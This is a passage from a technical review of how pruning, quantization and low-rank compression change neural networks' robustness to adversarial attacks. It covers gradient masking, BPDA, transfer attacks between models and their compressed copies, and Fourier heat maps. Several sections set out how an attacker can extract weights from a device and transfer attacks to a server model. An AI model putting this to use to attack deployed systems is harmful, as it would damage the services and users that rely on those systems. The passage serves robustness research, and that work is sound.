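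Two changes that Barsbey and colleagues derived from their theory reduced the losses. The first was to prune every layer until it had lost the same share of its total filter norm, rather than the same share of its filters, which let some layers keep more filters than others. This agrees with the benchmark's finding about layers. The second was a penalty during training that made the largest 5% of filters in each layer more equal in size. Retraining after pruning did not remove the conflict between compressibility and robustness, and could even make it worse, since robust accuracy deteriorated much faster than clean accuracy under this procedure.

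Low-rank networks are built with thin matrices, so they need no separate pruning step. Savostianova and colleagues found plain low-rank networks less robust to FGSM than full-size ones. Barsbey and colleagues later observed the same tendency in fully connected networks and ResNet-18 under a stronger attack, an automatically tuned version of PGD. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy also fell as the networks became more compressible, so lower clean accuracy did not fully explain the loss of robustness.

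Fine-tuning can introduce this weakness into an existing model. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on captioned photographs, with a penalty that favoured a few rows of weights. When they tested it on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's labels, robustness fell as the penalty increased, although they had not removed any weights. Many developers build systems on CLIP's image encoder, and those systems could inherit the weakness even if the developers don't compress anything.

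### How rounding hides gradients

Quantization can make a network look robust by breaking the attack. Suppose a network rounds each activation, the output of a neuron, to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which takes two bits to store. An activation of 0.40 becomes 1/3. Raising it to 0.49 leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows gradients has no direction to move in. Raising it to 0.51 changes the rounded value to 2/3, and the network may be very sensitive to that slightly larger change, but the gradient doesn't reflect it. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is also why plain PGD fails against JPEG's rounding.

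Rounding only the weights has no such effect, because the weights stay the same while the attacker changes the image. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports no apparent robustness in networks with quantized weights alone. For networks that also had quantized activations, the paper compares the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, with ZOO, which estimates them from the network's outputs. ZOO failed more often, but its successful changes were much smaller, so the gradient attack had missed small adversarial changes that existed.

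Another sign of masking is that an attacker does worse with full access to the network than without it. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports this for a ResNet-18 with two-bit quantization, tanh activations and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 71.0% when the attacker could use its gradients, but only 61.6% under a black-box attack, which doesn't use them. A similar network with a capped rectifier instead of tanh had the expected order, with 48.9% accuracy when the attacker had access to gradients and 59.4% otherwise. It was also slightly less robust than the full-precision model.

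Restarting the same attack from more random points doesn't solve the problem of gradient masking. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020), binary networks were clearly more accurate under attack than full-precision ones even after 20 random restarts, but they failed standard checks for gradient masking. An attacker can get around the rounding by using BPDA, as with JPEG compression, or by computing the attack on a full-precision copy of the network.

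### Eight-bit and half-pruned networks in 2026

Masking should matter less with eight bits than with two, because 256 levels make each rounding step 85 times smaller. Rehman and Shafique (2026) found support for this in *AERIAL*, which tests a network that processes brain signals instead of images. The network, EEGNet, is a small convolutional network that uses electrical recordings from the scalp to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. They used recordings from nine people, with three training runs for each, and attacked the network using PGD with 20 steps, five random restarts and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 on the standardized signal.

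| Version of EEGNet | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision, 32 bits | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 30% of weights removed | 57.5% | 23.1% |
| 50% of weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of weights removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 8 bits, trained further with rounding | 57.5% | 22.5% |

The network with 70% of its weights removed had the highest accuracy under attack, only two points below its clean accuracy. But its clean accuracy was hardly better than guessing among four classes, so Rehman and Shafique rightly refused to count it as robust. Heavy pruning would look like a mild defence if only accuracy under attack were reported.

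Among the versions that still worked, compression made almost no difference. The same was true of a second network, ShallowConvNet, whose accuracy under PGD was about 42% whether it was at full precision, had half its weights removed, or was quantized to eight bits. Removing half the weights is mild compared with the 90% and 99% removed in the image benchmark, and none of these networks had adversarial training, so the results don't contradict the losses there.

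Rehman and Shafique checked for gradient masking by computing attacks on the full-precision EEGNet and applying them to the two eight-bit versions. Accuracy was 22.8% and 22.7%, slightly higher than under direct attacks, so the eight-bit networks' own gradients were evidently useful to an attacker. These tests simulated eight-bit arithmetic in a way that lets gradients pass through. When they ran one set of networks on a small device, its predictions matched the simulation's in 95% to 98% of cases. Parts of the networks still ran at 32 bits on the device, so this did not test fully eight-bit hardware.

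### Attacks that carry over between a model and its copy

Compressed models often run on phones and other devices that users control. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) notes that such models are usually easy to access. Someone who extracts the weights can run a gradient attack on the copy as often as they like, then use the resulting adversarial examples against the full model on a company's server. If the full model is public, an attacker can also prepare adversarial examples on it and use them against compressed copies without extracting weights from a device.

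Rehman and Shafique measured both directions by transfer efficiency,

TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct),

where each A is the target model's accuracy: without an attack, under an attack computed on the other model, and under a direct attack. A value of 1 means that the borrowed attack does as much damage as a direct one.

| Network and compressed version | Full model to copy | Copy to full model |
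|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, half-pruned | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| EEGNet, 8 bits, rounded after training | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| ShallowConvNet, half-pruned | 0.897 | 0.904 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8 bits, rounded after training | 0.979 | 0.996 |

Pruning weakened attack transfer for all nine people, in both directions and in both networks, but it gave little practical protection. A direct attack lowered the half-pruned EEGNet's accuracy from 58.4% to 23.6%, so a transferred attack with an efficiency of 0.963 would lower it to about 25%.

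The two kinds of compression may differ because pruning changes a network's gradient more than rounding does. On EEGNet, the cosine similarity between the full model's gradient and the compressed copy's was 0.921 after half-pruning and 0.998 after eight-bit rounding. If the loss is roughly linear, an ℓ2 step along one model's gradient raises the other's loss by that fraction of the best possible increase. These fractions are close to the measured efficiencies, though the attacks used the ℓ∞ norm. Rehman and Shafique consider the connection suggestive but unproven, because the correlation across people was not consistently significant.

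Image classifiers behave much the same way. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes attacks computed on a ResNet-50 and used against other architectures and their pruned versions. Pruning made no significant difference to how well the attacks transferred. A study that *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* summarizes found that attacks transferred in both directions between original and compressed models, and between different compressed versions of one model. How well they transferred depended heavily on the model, the attack and the compression method.

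*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) makes the stronger claim that transfer attacks often succeed more against quantized models than against full-precision ones. It gives no measurements where it makes this claim, and the EEG results offer little support for it. The claim may hold for networks quantized to only a few bits, where gradient masking weakens direct attacks but not transfer attacks.

Universal perturbations would be especially convenient for attacking many devices because an attacker can compute one in advance, whereas ordinary adversarial examples need a new calculation for each input. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested them on pruned and quantized networks and found noticeably different results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one dataset will hold on another.

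### Heat maps of pruned networks

Accuracy under attack doesn't reveal whether compression changes a network's response to fine detail. Fourier heat maps measure that response directly, though with single waves instead of optimized attacks. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), Ueno, Hayashi and Kato compared a full ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with versions that had lost 90% of their weights. At each frequency, they calculated the relative rise in error,

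D = 100 × (E_pruned − E_full) / E_full,

and averaged it over a low band and a high band. The low band contains waves whose cycles across and down the image add up to at most eight.

| Pruning method | Clean accuracy | Rise in error, low band | Rise in error, high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | – | – |
| OBD | 93.6% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| HAP | 95.8% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| AdaSAP | 89.6% | 12.5% | 15.3% |
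| The authors' method | 96.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

OBD and HAP choose which weights to remove by estimating how much the loss would rise without them. The researchers trained every network, including the unpruned one, to tolerate small changes to its weights. Only their method enlarges those changes as the network gets sparser, by a factor of about 3.2 at 90% sparsity.

Three of the four methods had a larger relative rise in error in the low band than in the high band, the opposite of what one would expect if pruning mainly increased sensitivity to fine detail. But the absolute rise could still be larger in the high band. For example, if the full network mislabeled 10% of images with low-frequency noise and 50% with high-frequency noise, OBD's figures would mean about 0.9 extra percentage points of error in the low band and 1.9 in the high band.

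Lost clean accuracy also accounts for some of the increases in error. AdaSAP's network was 6.5 points less accurate than the full one even without added noise. HAP's increase is harder to explain this way, because its clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points while its error in the low band rose by a tenth.

Older heat maps differ even more between methods. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compares six ways of removing 80% of the weights from a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Two traditional methods, which prune either gradually during training or once at the end, increased error at many frequencies, in places by 10 percentage points. Methods that return to an earlier point in the training schedule after each round of pruning, and then retrain, reduced error somewhat across much of the spectrum. The largest improvements, up to 50 points at some frequencies,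 came from methods that never train the weights and only choose which random ones to keep.

Diffenderfer and colleagues proposed that earlier studies found harm from pruning because they used unsuitable methods. One of these studies, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), found that pruned ImageNet networks were much more sensitive to image corruptions. It also linked pruning errors to "low frequency attributes", by which it meant features that are rare in the training data, not low spatial frequencies.

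Together, the two sets of heat maps don't support a general rule that compression makes networks either more or less sensitive to high frequencies. They also don't establish how attacks on pruned networks behave, because a network can withstand each wave on its own and still fail against a combination of them. A more direct test would be to compare the Fourier transforms of successful attacks on the same network before and after pruning.

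At least one pruning method, FSRP, is based on the assumption that adversarial examples exist mainly at high frequencies. It chooses which filters to remove by the high-frequency content of their outputs. Piras and colleagues include FSRP in their survey but not in their benchmark results. Low-frequency attacks succeed against many networks, so a test of FSRP would have to include them.
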